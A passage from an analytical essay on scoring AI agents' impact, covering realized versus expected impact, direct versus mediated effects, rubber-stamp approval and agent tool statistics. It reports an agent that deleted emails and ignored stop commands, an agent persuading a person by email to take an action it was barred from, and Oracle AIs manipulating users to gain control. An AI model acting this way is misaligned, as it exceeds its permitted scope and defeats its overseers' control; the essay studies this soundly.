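| Realized, on average | 1 | 1.198 |

Expected and realized impact are close here only because the rare action is not very bad. If its effect were 100,000, the agent's expected impact would be about 101 per run, but its realized average after 500 runs without the rare action would still be 1.

The unit of attribution matters here too, because a model's record across all its users can be a good estimate of its expected impact. Over a million independent runs, the agent would take the rare action about 1,000 times, and its realized average would be very close to 1.099. But runs of the same model may not be independent. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model could share vulnerabilities. If a change to a popular website triggered the rare action in every copy at once, a million earlier runs without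 that action would have been poor evidence of what would happen after the change.

### Arguments for and against realized impact

The best argument for realized impact is that other people can check it. If an agent handles refunds for a shop, an auditor can count the refunds, read the agent's logs and compare the shop with similar shops. Two experts who disagree about what an agent could do may have no comparable way to settle the question. However, the auditor can check only what happened. The baseline, which is what the shop would have done without the agent, is still an estimate, and two auditors with the same logs may disagree about it.

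Realized impact also reflects how people actually use an agent. Customers ignore some of its messages, staff overrule some of its decisions, and managers never assign it some of the tasks it could do. A score for potential impact would include effects that these people routinely prevent or never ask for.

Realized impact depends on luck. After 500 runs without incident, an agent with a small chance of taking a disastrous action can have the same score as an agent that could never take it. Two identical agents can also have different scores because only one was unlucky. Expected impact avoids this problem, since identical agents in identical use have the same expected impact whatever has happened so far.

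Near misses cause a similar problem. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer $500,000 instead of $50, and the payment fails only because the bank's system is down. The error has no realized impact on the shop's money, but it gives a scorer estimating expected impact valuable evidence that such errors are more likely than anyone thought. Official definitions separate AI incidents from hazards for a similar reason, and studies of chatbots separate actualized from potential disempowerment of users.

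Delayed effects are harder to score. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that a company uses to find job candidates, interview them, decide whom to hire and later analyze the hires' performance. Any bias could become entrenched before anyone notices it, and the worst consequences might show up only in data from many companies. A score based on realized impact after six months would omit most of these effects. A score based on expected impact could include them in principle, but only if the scorer thinks of the bias and can forecast its effects.

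A new system's realized impact is zero on the first day and may be uninformative for months. Expected impact is more informative during that time because a scorer can estimate it from records of similar systems.

Calculating expected impact requires someone to supply the probabilities. Suppose the scorer of the agent in the numerical example does not know that the chance of the rare action is 0.001 and has only the record of 500 runs without it. Such a record would still occur about 5 percent of the time if the chance were 0.006, so by the usual statistical standard the scorer can't rule out any probability up to about that figure. Expected impact per run could then be anywhere from 1 to about 1.6. That range is fairly narrow, but if the rare effect were 100,000, it would be from 1 to about 600. Ruling out a probability above 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without the rare action.

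Expected impact works best for frequent, moderate effects, because data on them accumulate quickly, and worst for rare disasters, which are the main reason not to rely on an agent's record alone. For rare disasters, a scorer should give a range instead of a single number and state the potential impact separately.

### From written code to finished software

Software development offers some of the best evidence on the gap between what AI tools produce and what changes as a result, because developers leave records at every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of how they used AI. It covers three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; supervised agents, which edit code while a developer watches;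 and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task and submit the result for review.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because some developers from the same year were probably using AI privately. They then compared the two developers' changes in output, relative to each one's usual output, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

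For all three kinds of tools together, commits rose by about 180 percent, the number of projects that a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases, the packaged versions of a program, by 30 percent. The separate estimates show how the effect shrinks between writing code and releasing software:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% |
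| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | No estimate |

The headline figures of 180 and 30 percent cover different tools. Autonomous agents could not publish a release themselves, so the 30 percent includes only autocomplete and supervised agents. For those two, commits rose by about 140 percent, still more than four times the increase in releases. Among supervised agents, the estimated change in releases also varied widely by product, from close to zero for GitHub's and OpenAI's tools to a 29 percent increase among adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference could be due to the tools or to the people who chose them.

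Demirer and colleagues say the effect shrinks because people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, more code has limited use unless people also do more work at these later stages. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, their formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if human effort stayed the same. This is not a forecast, because they describe the model as highly stylized and agents can also help with some of the later stages.

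The study measures only realized impact. Extra commits already count as a realized effect, as do extra releases, and the study does not test what the tools could do. The results show that an agent's realized impact can depend heavily on which outcome the scorer counts. A supervised agent would appear to multiply a developer's output by more than eight if the scorer counts lines of code, but to increase it by a fifth if the scorer counts releases.

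Measured impact also depends on the period and on what is counted as the agent. Supervised agents raised commits by 259 percent in the first week, when many people were probably experimenting, but by about 90 percent in weeks 11 to 20. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A score for "Claude Code" over that year therefore covers several models.

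The researchers did not assign tools at random, so people may have adopted them just as they were about to write more code anyway. To check this, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting increase of about 23 percent. Even if the timing of adoption explained that whole increase, timing would account for only a small part of the 109 percent increase for supervised agents.

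A more serious limitation for measuring impact is that the release estimates exclude anyone who published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. If AI tools enable these people to release software for the first time, the estimates would miss those releases. App store data partly fill this gap. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. These trends have no control group, and they do not show whether the additional apps are poor or users have not found them.

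### How much autonomy agents exercise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies the gap by measuring how long agents work before they stop or a person interrupts them. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

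The increase was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic takes this as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's 45 minutes is the time the agent actually ran, so the gap between them doesn't show that people use only a fraction of what the model can do. A fast agent could use its full capacity and still finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. METR's tests also involve no interruptions and no real consequences, and Anthropic itself says the figures are not directly comparable. The smooth growth is better evidence of an overhang, but it is indirect because the product and its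 users were changing at the same time.

The time an agent spends working measures its autonomy, not its efficacy. An agent can delete a customer database in a 45-second turn, or spend 45 minutes on a program that nobody will use.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring impact in its analysis of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its programming interface. It classified 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, though Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

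These figures describe actions, not their effects. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. It also analyzed each call separately, so it could not see the combined effect of a series of harmless-looking actions, or whether a person reviewed the result.

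The sample has another weakness for estimating expected impact, because Anthropic grouped similar actions, averaged their risk scores, and left out groups with too few calls or customers. This protects customers' privacy but can remove the one-in-a-thousand action that matters most. The probabilities may also change as users come to trust a product. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, so an estimate from a product's first months may not hold later.

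## Direct impact: when an effect counts as the agent's own

An agent's impact is direct when no human decision comes between its action and the effect. A person appeared to take part in most of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, but taking part could mean anything from typing the first instruction to checking every step. Only some of these roles put a human decision between the action and its effect.

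### Directness as a mark of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists directness of impact as one of four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, along with underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how to do it), goal-directedness and long-term planning. It defines directness as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human".

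Mediation is different from intervention. A person mediates an effect by acting on an agent's output, and intervenes by stepping in while the agent works. Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. The user of a search engine has to type queries, read papers and write up the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. The more agentic system needs less intervention, but its review still has little effect until somebody reads it. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness in their framework, which may be why mediation and intervention get confused. A measure of efficacy has to account only for mediation.

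*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) adopted the four characteristics for a catalogue of 67 systems available in 2024. In its wording, a system's actions "can affect the world with little to no human mediation". The word "can" makes this a test of potential impact. The wording also drops "intervention", so a system could pass even if a person watches it and sometimes interrupts. But "little to no" allows an unspecified amount of mediation.

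The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, replaces directness with the requirement that an agent can change its environment through tools. It covers human involvement separately, under autonomy, where the minimum is a system that plans and carries out work together with its user. An agent can therefore act directly on its environment while a person works alongside it. This separation seems right, because how closely someone supervises an agent is a separate matter from whether its effects depend on someone's decision.

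Both editions contrast a chatbot that writes malicious code, which a user then runs, with an agent that hacks a website by itself. The code could be identical in both cases.

### Direct and mediated effects in numbers

Statisticians call an effect indirect if it goes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and direct if it does not, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) explains. For an AI agent's impact, the mediator is what a person does.

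Suppose a hospital's agent adjusts a patient's infusion pump and also advises a clinician, who may give tablets of a second drug. Let A be 1 if the agent is at work and 0 if it is not. Let H be the number of extra tablets the clinician gives because of the advice, and Y the fall in the patient's blood pressure, in points:

H = 0.5A

Y = 2A + 3H

When the agent is running, the clinician gives an extra half tablet. The pump lowers the patient's blood pressure by 2 points and the half tablet lowers it by 1.5, so the agent's total effect is 3.5 points.

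Judea Pearl defined three quantities that apply to this case, which *Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) sets out:

- **Natural direct effect:** turn the agent on, but keep the clinician's action as it would have been without the agent. H stays at 0, and Y rises from 0 to 2.
- **Natural indirect effect:** leave the pump as it would be without the agent, but change the clinician's action to what it would be with the agent. H becomes 0.5, and Y rises from 0 to 1.5.
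- **Controlled direct effect:** turn the agent on while holding the clinician's action at some chosen value. With two extra tablets, Y rises from 6 to 8, so the effect is again 2.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 3.5 because the pump and the tablets work independently. If the two drugs instead strengthen each other, the equation for Y gains the term A × H and the total effect becomes 4. The natural direct effect is still 2 and the natural indirect effect is still 1.5. The other 0.5 occurs only when both drugs are present, so a scorer could add it to either share. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) also notes that there is more than one way to divide a total effect.

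The natural direct effect is difficult to measure because it describes a situation that does not normally occur, in which the agent runs the pump and the clinician behaves as if there were no agent. Pearl acknowledges in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (reissued in 2013) that the effect's average size cannot generally be determined from data without further assumptions. With software, however, an experiment can sometimes create this situation. For randomly chosen patients, the hospital could let the agent control the pump but hide its advice from the clinician, then compare these patients with others who have no agent. This would work as long as the clinician did not notice the pump's changes and respond to them.

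### Four places for a person

A person can set an agent's task, approve its actions, interpret its output, or be affected by what it does. Staufer and colleagues use a scale with five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), but it leaves out people who are affected by the agent without ever using it.

An agent's effect can still be direct when someone else sets its task. If a fund manager tells a trading agent to reduce risk and it sells shares, her decision comes before the agent's action, so it does not come between that action and the sale. If setting the task made an effect indirect, almost no agent would have direct impact, because someone sets nearly every agent's task. The sale would still be direct if she had specified the shares and the price, although the agent would have decided much less.

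When a person **interprets an agent's output**, the effect is normally mediated. If a radiologist reads an agent's summary of a scan and chooses a treatment, the treatment depends on her decision, so it is a mediated effect whether or not her free choice also breaks the causal chain. If a clerk instead copies an agent's figures into a payment system without reading them, the payments are direct effects of the agent, because the clerk decides nothing about the figures.

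An effect on a person can be direct, because the person affected is at the end of the causal chain. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the injury is direct. When the person also reacts, there can be both kinds of effect. If an agent phones a customer at night, waking her is a direct effect, but her decision to cancel her contract is a mediated one. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how an agent could exploit this difference. An agent that is allowed to send emails but not to take a certain action could persuade someone else by email to take it.

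If direct impact is defined by the absence of a decision, the distress a chatbot's cruel reply may cause is, oddly, direct, because the reader has decided nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably classify it as mediated, since the reader has to interpret the reply. Ignoring distress merely because a chatbot has no tools would not be a useful rule, but a scorer who counts the distress should accept that the chatbot has some direct impact.

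**Approving an action** is the hardest case, because approval can be a real decision or an automatic click.

### Routine approval

Suppose an agent proposes refunds and a supervisor approves or rejects them. The customer receives the proposed amount multiplied by the supervisor's answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Neither a proposal nor an approval produces a refund on its own. If the supervisor approves only when there is a proposal, the natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the customer receives the whole refund. Like the extra 0.5 in the hospital example, the refund requires both the direct route and the route through the supervisor.

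Comparing two proposals is more informative than comparing one proposal with no proposal. Suppose the correct refund is $50 and the agent proposes $500. If the supervisor would approve either amount, her decision doesn't change, so the extra $450 is entirely a direct effect of the agent's proposal. If she would reject the $500, the result depends on her judgement.

An approval should make an effect mediated only if the approver would have rejected a materially worse action. Someone who would approve anything has in effect given blanket permission in advance. Effects that pass through the same approval screen can therefore be mediated when the approver has time to review each action, but direct when the approver is too rushed to reject a bad one. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have less time to consider each one, and they ask whether minimum review times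 could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

An approval rate alone cannot show whether a supervisor is evaluating the proposals. Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 proposed refunds, ten of which are wrong, and each approves 99 percent. One rejects the ten wrong refunds, while the other rejects ten at random and probably approves all the wrong ones. A better test would be to insert deliberately wrong proposals and count how many each supervisor catches.

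Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show how often users let the agent act without asking for approval. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Neither source shows how often people reject an agent's action.

Approval also has to be enforced by something other than the agent's instructions. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which a user asked an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on its own. The agent lost this restriction when its software shortened its record of the conversation. It began deleting emails and ignored commands to stop until the user ended the process. The agent was meant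 only to advise, but its potential impact was direct from the start because it had access to delete emails.

### One causal step

Saito and colleagues mainly discuss a legal test that defines directness differently. Under the law of armed conflict, armies may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance on what counts as taking a direct part. Among other requirements, a civilian's act must cause the harm "in one causal step" or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that directly causes it.

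This test differs from a but-for test. Paying for weapons may be indispensable to an attack and still be indirect, while a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the attack would have succeeded without one. Distance in time or space does not matter, so a person who lays a mine can directly cause an explosion much later. A "step" therefore cannot mean every physical event between the act and its effect. Saito and colleagues explain that the person who laid the mine had already fixed the decisions that the device later carries out. On that reading, a new step seems to begin when someone or something makes a new decision.

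Saito and colleagues apply the test to three civilian hackers. The first drafts an attack script with a language model and launches it himself, and the second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both cause the harm directly, because they still make the decisions that produce it. The third gives a goal to a system of agents and leaves it to plan and carry out the attack. Saito and colleagues argue that his act fails the one-step standard, since the system makes the crucial decisions after his involvement ends. He is not part of a joint operation either, because that rule assumes other people whose conduct the law can classify. This puts him in the same category as weapons researchers and manufacturers, which they think defeats the purpose of the rule.

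The one-step test concerns people's responsibility, but it can also apply to agents, where it gives a different answer from a definition based on human decisions. Suppose a planning agent tells a sub-agent to free up storage, and the sub-agent decides to delete a customer database. Under the definition based on human decisions, the deletion is part of the planning agent's direct impact because no person made a decision in between, whereas under the one-step test it is direct only for the sub-agent.

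The definition based on human decisions is better for measuring efficacy. With the one-step test, a developer could reduce an agent's score by splitting it into a planner and several workers, even if the same databases were deleted. The one-step test is more useful for finding which of several agents made the decision that mattered.

### Where digital action belongs in the matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix has no column for digital acts that need no human decision, such as executing a trade or deploying new code to a payment system. But its physical column is broader than its definition suggests, because they name controllers of critical infrastructure, along with humanoid robots, as examples of the highest level. A power grid controller sends digital commands, as a trading agent does, but its commands move physical switches.

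By their criteria of persistence, reversibility and consequences for others, executing a trade and deploying code are both more like driving a car on a public road than playing a board game. A completed trade persists, and the seller can usually undo it only by buying back at the new price. If an agent deploys faulty code that stops shops from accepting cards for an hour, engineers can restore the old version, but they can't recover the sales the shops lost.

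Suppose the agent has intermediate control. Each possible placement then has a different cost:

| Placement of the digital act | Score | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | E.2 | The effects are real, and nobody can simply reset them |
| Mediated | E.3 | No person has to turn the output into an effect |
| Physical, as now defined | E.4 | The agent handles no tangible object |
| New column between mediated and physical | E.4 | The self-driving car rises to E.5, and the scale needs an E.6 |
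| Physical column widened to all unmediated action on the real world | E.4 | Even trivial digital acts score at least E.3 |

Widening the physical column is the best of these options. It keeps the E.0 to E.5 scale and scores an agent that acts without a human decision higher than an adviser with the same level of control. The problem with trivial acts already exists, since a robot vacuum cleaner with constrained control of a physical environment scores E.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools would also keep its published E.3 if its control counted as constrained. But scorers would have to judge control carefully, because renaming a shared file and moving a car would then fall in the same column.

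### What 177,000 agent tools can do

Stein's study of 177,436 tools gives some idea of how common direct action is becoming. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to data and software. Programs called servers each make one or more tools available to an agent. Stein collected public servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were not servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388.

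The same model then used each tool's name, description and inputs to classify it as a perception, reasoning or action tool. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The categories come from CAISI, a US government center for AI standards. They don't have the matrix's gap, because executing a trade and moving a robotic arm both count as action.

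| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Perception tools are the most numerous, but people download action tools more. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, and from 21 to 71 percent among tools from registered companies. Stein attributes the increase mainly to general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

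To check the labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7. If people disagreed with the model at the same rate across the whole collection, they would dispute the labels of about 34,000 tools. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain an increase from 27 to 65 percent unless they became much more common over time or affected the most popular tools.

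The download figures are weaker evidence. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, and Stein treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine perception tools and one action tool, an installation counts as 10 percent action, even if the agent uses only the action tool. An agent may also use a browser tool just to read pages. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

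An action tool gives an agent potential direct impact, but the "action" label doesn't show whether a person approves each use. Stein similarly notes that autonomy depends on how someone configures an agent, not on its tools. Phone calls and messages to people also count as actions, though their most important effects are often mediated.

Stein's separate analysis of payment tools comes closer to separating direct from mediated impact. It sorts servers into those that only show payment information, those that create a payment request or link, and those that execute a payment, either through a company such as Stripe or directly. With a link, someone still has to decide to pay. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures count available software, so they do not measure how much money agents moved.

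### Indirect impacts of wide adoption

Statisticians use "indirect" for effects that pass through a mediator, but Shavit and colleagues use "indirect impacts" for the collective results of many AI systems in use and of society's reaction to them. Their examples are races to adopt agents, displacement of workers, changes in the balance between attackers and defenders, and failures that affect many systems at once.

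Some of these impacts involve no human decision. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan approval chatbot normally fails 1 percent of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. If a shared fault disables every copy at once, loan approvals stop. Each failure is direct in the sense that no human decision intervenes, although the shutdown is an indirect impact by their definition.

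Mediated impact requires a person to act on a particular output from an agent, as when the clinician reads the agent's advice and gives the extra half tablet. Other indirect impacts depend on human decisions but lack this link. In their example of an adoption race, a software company starts using coding agents without supervision because it thinks a competitor is already doing so. Its managers may never have seen any of the competitor's code.

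## Mediated impact: whether effects through people should count

An agent's output may determine very little or almost all of what a person does when she acts on it. For example, a hospital agent might monitor patients with diabetes. It can inform a nurse that a patient's blood sugar is rising and leave her to decide what to do. It can advise her to give more insulin. It can try to persuade her by describing patients who became ill because their nurses waited. It can also instruct her to give an exact dose at an exact time, which she then does. Any of these outputs has mediated impact if the nurse does something she would not otherwise have done.

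These forms overlap. A forecast of dangerously high blood sugar works as advice if every nurse knows how to respond to it. Persuasion can also turn into manipulation. According to *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), the difference depends on the information given and on how the influence works, how transparent it is and how much autonomy it leaves the user.

An agent can change what people do even after they have made up their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that when a user asks an assistant to carry out a decision, the response can determine whether the user acts and what action they take. Suppose a man decides to resign and asks for a letter, but the assistant drafts a request for shorter hours. If he sends it without reading it closely, the effect is almost direct, because he chose to send a letter but didn't choose what it said.

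### The argument for leaving it out

The main argument for excluding mediated impact is that a free and informed human act breaks the causal chain between what came before it and what follows, and that acting on advice is such an act. The effects of following advice would therefore be attributed to the person who followed it, however persuasive the advice was.

The premise about causal chains comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who defended it in a 1959 book. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes their formula. Under it, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. The House of Lords relied on this idea in the case of a man who died after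 injecting himself with a drug the defendant had supplied. The court held that the supplier had not caused the man to inject the drug, because his decision was voluntary and informed.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defends the rule by arguing that without some such limit, a student's success in an exam would be equally the achievement of her parents, teachers and doctors, and people would lose the sense that their successes and failures were their own. The rule also matches how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which pick out abnormal events and human choices as causes. Most people would probably say that the nurse, not the agent, caused what happened to her patient.

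### Causing and being responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using the idea of a cause to assign responsibility from using it to explain why something happened or to predict what will happen under given conditions. Prediction requires the whole set of conditions that produce an outcome, while assigning responsibility means picking out one of them. An efficacy score is closer to prediction, because someone who asks how much power a dosing agent has wants to know what would change for patients if the hospital switched it on. The nurse's decision is part of the answer, but the agent's contribution still counts.

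Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the rule about intervening acts, similarly conceded that the doctrine behind it was not "a scientific theory about the universe", since researchers can and do study the causes of human behavior.

Causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can be liable for harm that only an employee caused, and someone who causes harm may have done nothing unlawful. Modern law holds only people and organizations responsible, so if efficacy required legal responsibility, an AI agent that crashed a market by itself would have no efficacy.

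Hart and Honoré would resist this separation, because they thought that ordinary causal judgements also trace an effect back no further than a deliberate human act. But courts have not applied their formula consistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a case in which a woman poured acid over a former lover. His injuries left him in constant pain, and he later requested and received euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind. His choice was deliberate and informed, yet the Court of Appeal ruled that a jury should decide whether the attack had caused his death, and should consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder.

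The formula also fits an adviser badly, because it concerns a second person who exploits a situation for his own purposes. A nurse who follows a dosing agent's advice is using the agent for the purpose the hospital bought it for.

### Whether reliance is free and informed

Even if free and informed acts did break causal chains, people don't always rely on AI freely or with full information. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write in romantic messages and appeared to send the replies word for word. A few later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect people's own values.

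The people affected may not notice. A higher share of user ratings were positive for conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of disempowerment than for other conversations. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts language that subtly steers users toward specific choices as manipulation, and users who don't notice the steering can't correct for it.

English courts have sometimes set a high standard for an informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a man who stood to inherit from his victim and encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending to kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking but not why the man was offering it. The trial judge told the jury that this ignorance could make the victim's decision to drink uninformed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. By that standard, a client's decision to trade may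 be uninformed if she does not know that her AI adviser's owner earns a commission on every trade.

This reply justifies counting only part of mediated impact. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Most people who follow a recipe or a suggested route presumably know what they are doing. If effects through people counted only when the agent had deceived or pressured someone, a dishonest adviser would score higher than an honest one whose advice was followed just as often. That might suit a measure of manipulation, but not a measure of efficacy, because the honest adviser changes just as much.

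### Free decisions in large numbers

The invented investment adviser sent recommendations to 100,000 clients, and 20 percent of them made a trade they would not otherwise have made. If each client has a 20 percent chance of doing so and decides independently, 95 percent of such mailings will lead to between about 19,750 and 20,250 of these trades. The firm can therefore count on moving roughly $20 million by sending the advice, even though no client has to follow it. The range would be much wider if clients copied one another, or if a fall in the market changed all their minds at once.

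Predictability alone does not show that the advice caused the trades. A program that recommended whatever clients were already about to buy would have predictable results, even though its advice caused none of the purchases. For a single client, it may be impossible to tell whether the advice made a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advice can contribute to a decision even when no one can show that the person would have decided differently without it. With 100,000 clients, the firm could withhold the recommendation from a random group and compare their trades with those of the other clients.

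### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients with the same insulin-dosing system. In the first, the system sets the dose on a pump. In the second, it displays a dose and a nurse always enters it. If mediated impact does not count, the system could have a large impact in the first hospital and none in the second, even though the patients receive identical treatment.

A defender of the exclusion could reply that a nurse who would enter any dose is not really deciding, so the effect is direct in both hospitals. On that view, the system's score would depend on whether the nurse pays attention. If she checked each dose carefully against the patient's record and always agreed with it, her decisions would be free and informed, so the exclusion would apply in full. The score would drop to zero even though she had not changed any dose.

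The hospitals differ more when the nurse sometimes rejects the system's suggestions. Suppose the system suggests 1,000 doses a month in each hospital. Of these, 400 differ from the doses on the hospital's old paper chart, and one of the 400 is dangerously high. Whenever the nurse rejects a suggestion, she uses the chart.

| What the nurse does | Suggestions followed | Doses the system changes | Dangerous doses given |
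| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nurse, since the system sets the dose | 1,000 | 400 | 1 |
| Enters every dose | 1,000 | 400 | 1 |
| Rejects only the dangerous dose | 999 | 399 | 0 |
| Rejects 100 doses at random | 900 | 360 on average | 0.9 on average |
| Rejects every dose that differs from the chart | 600 | 0 | 0 |

A nurse who rejects only the dangerous dose prevents the system's worst effect and barely changes its usual impact. A nurse who rejects every dose that differs from the chart still follows 60 percent of the suggestions, but the system has no impact on her patients because she would have given those doses anyway. The number of rejected suggestions, like a supervisor's approval rate, is therefore a poor measure of the system's impact unless we know which suggestions were rejected.

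Some hospital staff have behaved almost like the nurse who always agrees. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, staff in two European intensive care units overruled only 59 of the 3,285 insulin doses a program suggested, lowering the dose in 54 of those cases. In a smaller trial, *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations, raising the dose in 8 of those cases. Staff can also defer more at one step of a treatment than at another. *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management* reports that nurses in home care followed about 96 percent of a system's adjustments to patients' long-acting insulin, but physicians had ignored its recommendation for the initial dose in eight of nine cases. These figures don't measure how many of the doses staff would have chosen without the system.

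A hospital can change how much power a system has without changing what it recommends. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* describes a unit where some patients' blood sugar fell too low under a new dosing protocol. The unit then changed the protocol's status from "binding" to "guiding" and encouraged nurses to compare it with their own assessments.

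### Systems that only answer questions

An older debate in AI safety concerns Oracle AI, whose impact would be almost entirely mediated. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They conclude that an Oracle much more intelligent than people might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most Oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating users through their answers.

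That claim about motives is speculative, but an Oracle could be powerful without any wish to manipulate. An honest answer to a central bank's question about interest rates could affect millions of mortgages, while the same system's answers to a student's homework questions might change almost nothing. An Oracle's power depends on who asks, what they can do and whether they believe the answer. People in authority also rely on others to act, so a definition that counted only direct impact would rank a general who never fires a weapon below any of her soldiers.

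Restricting an Oracle to answering questions limits it, because people can ignore its answers or stop asking. An automatic insulin pump, by contrast, gives the patient insulin whether or not anyone agrees. But the chance to refuse is worth much less if users can't tell good answers from bad ones, as would often happen with an Oracle far more capable than they are.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

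A system that only makes forecasts, without recommending anything, can still affect what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps to fulfill itself. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and make the prediction false.

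In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can have one. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true. With ŷ for the published forecast and y for the outcome, a response function describes how one affects the other:

y = R(ŷ)

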